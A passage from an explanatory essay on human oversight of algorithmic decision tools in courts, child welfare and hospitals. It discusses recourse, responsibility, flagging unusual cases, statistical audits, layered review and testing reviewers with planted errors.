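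Another reason is recourse, the chance to make one's case to someone who can change the decision. A defendant may want to explain that he missed court because he was in hospital, and he can't explain that to a formula. Green objects that a right to ask for human review after the decision puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they have the right or can't afford to use it. This is a good reason to make review easier to get, or to offer it before the decision takes effect. But after hearing the defendant's explanation, the judge still has to decide how much it lowers the risk.

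People also want someone to be responsible. A judge has to sign the order and give reasons, and the defendant can appeal. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an account by Sterz and colleagues in which effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions and the right motives. A call screener may meet all four conditions for checking a family's records, but lack the knowledge to judge the weights in a model with hundreds of factors. It would be fair to hold her responsible for the records, but responsibility for the weights belongs to the people who built the model and the managers who chose it.

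Most of Green's evidence doesn't undermine these arguments for having a person in the process. But they don't justify using an inaccurate tool on the grounds that human reviewers will correct its predictions, as courts and agencies often do.

### Designs that ask less of one person

Checking every output is unpleasant as well as difficult. In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to award points wrongly. The workshops explored what overseers want from their software, so they can't show which approach catches the most mistakes.

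Software could flag unusual cases for reviewers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with their red message about the third bathroom, and it helped. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual and why the price was wrong. A real system would have to find such cases itself, and reviewers might start to ignore its flags if most were false alarms.

Green reports that asking reviewers for their own estimate before they see the score has also worked well in experiments. But it takes time, and a reviewer who has committed to an estimate may be slower to accept a better one. Green lists two other measures that agencies already use but still need evaluation: training, and requiring a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override.

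Some mistakes only become visible across many cases. Suppose a tool gives a group of defendants a risk of 30% when their true risk is 20%. A judge who sees 25 of them would expect seven or eight to reoffend. If only five do, that could easily be chance. An analyst who looks at 400 would expect 120 to reoffend and find that about 80 did. If the score were right, chance would rarely take the number below 100. She can see that the score is wrong without knowing the formula, and the developers can then correct it for everyone.

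Researchers have often found errors in this way. Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail in New York revealed a pattern in judges' mistakes that no single case could have shown. But an analyst has to choose which groups to examine. If she looks at age and charge separately, she may miss that the tool overestimates risk only for young defendants with a violent charge. She also lacks outcomes for defendants whom judges detained. And the correction comes too late for the defendants whose cases revealed the mistake.

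*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that combines several kinds of review in at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer might watch for declining accuracy over many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might order retraining if patient reports suggest a problem. In a court, the judge would check the facts of each case, analysts would compare scores with outcomes, and a separate body would have the power to suspend the tool. Each person would need to understand only part of the system. The paper includes a template and worked examples from several fields, and it lists many questions that research still has to answer. One risk is that people in each layer will assume that someone in another has caught a mistake.

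An agency could also test its reviewers by giving them cases with known errors. The apartment experiments used this method in the laboratory, and the software fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of it. An agency shouldn't give false scores to real defendants or families, but it could use closed cases. If reviewers caught 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably lie between about 26% and 54%. The test would also need correct scores, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

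The kinds of errors planted in a test of reviewers would matter as much as their number. If the only errors were missing records, the test would overstate how well reviewers could protect people from a badly designed model.
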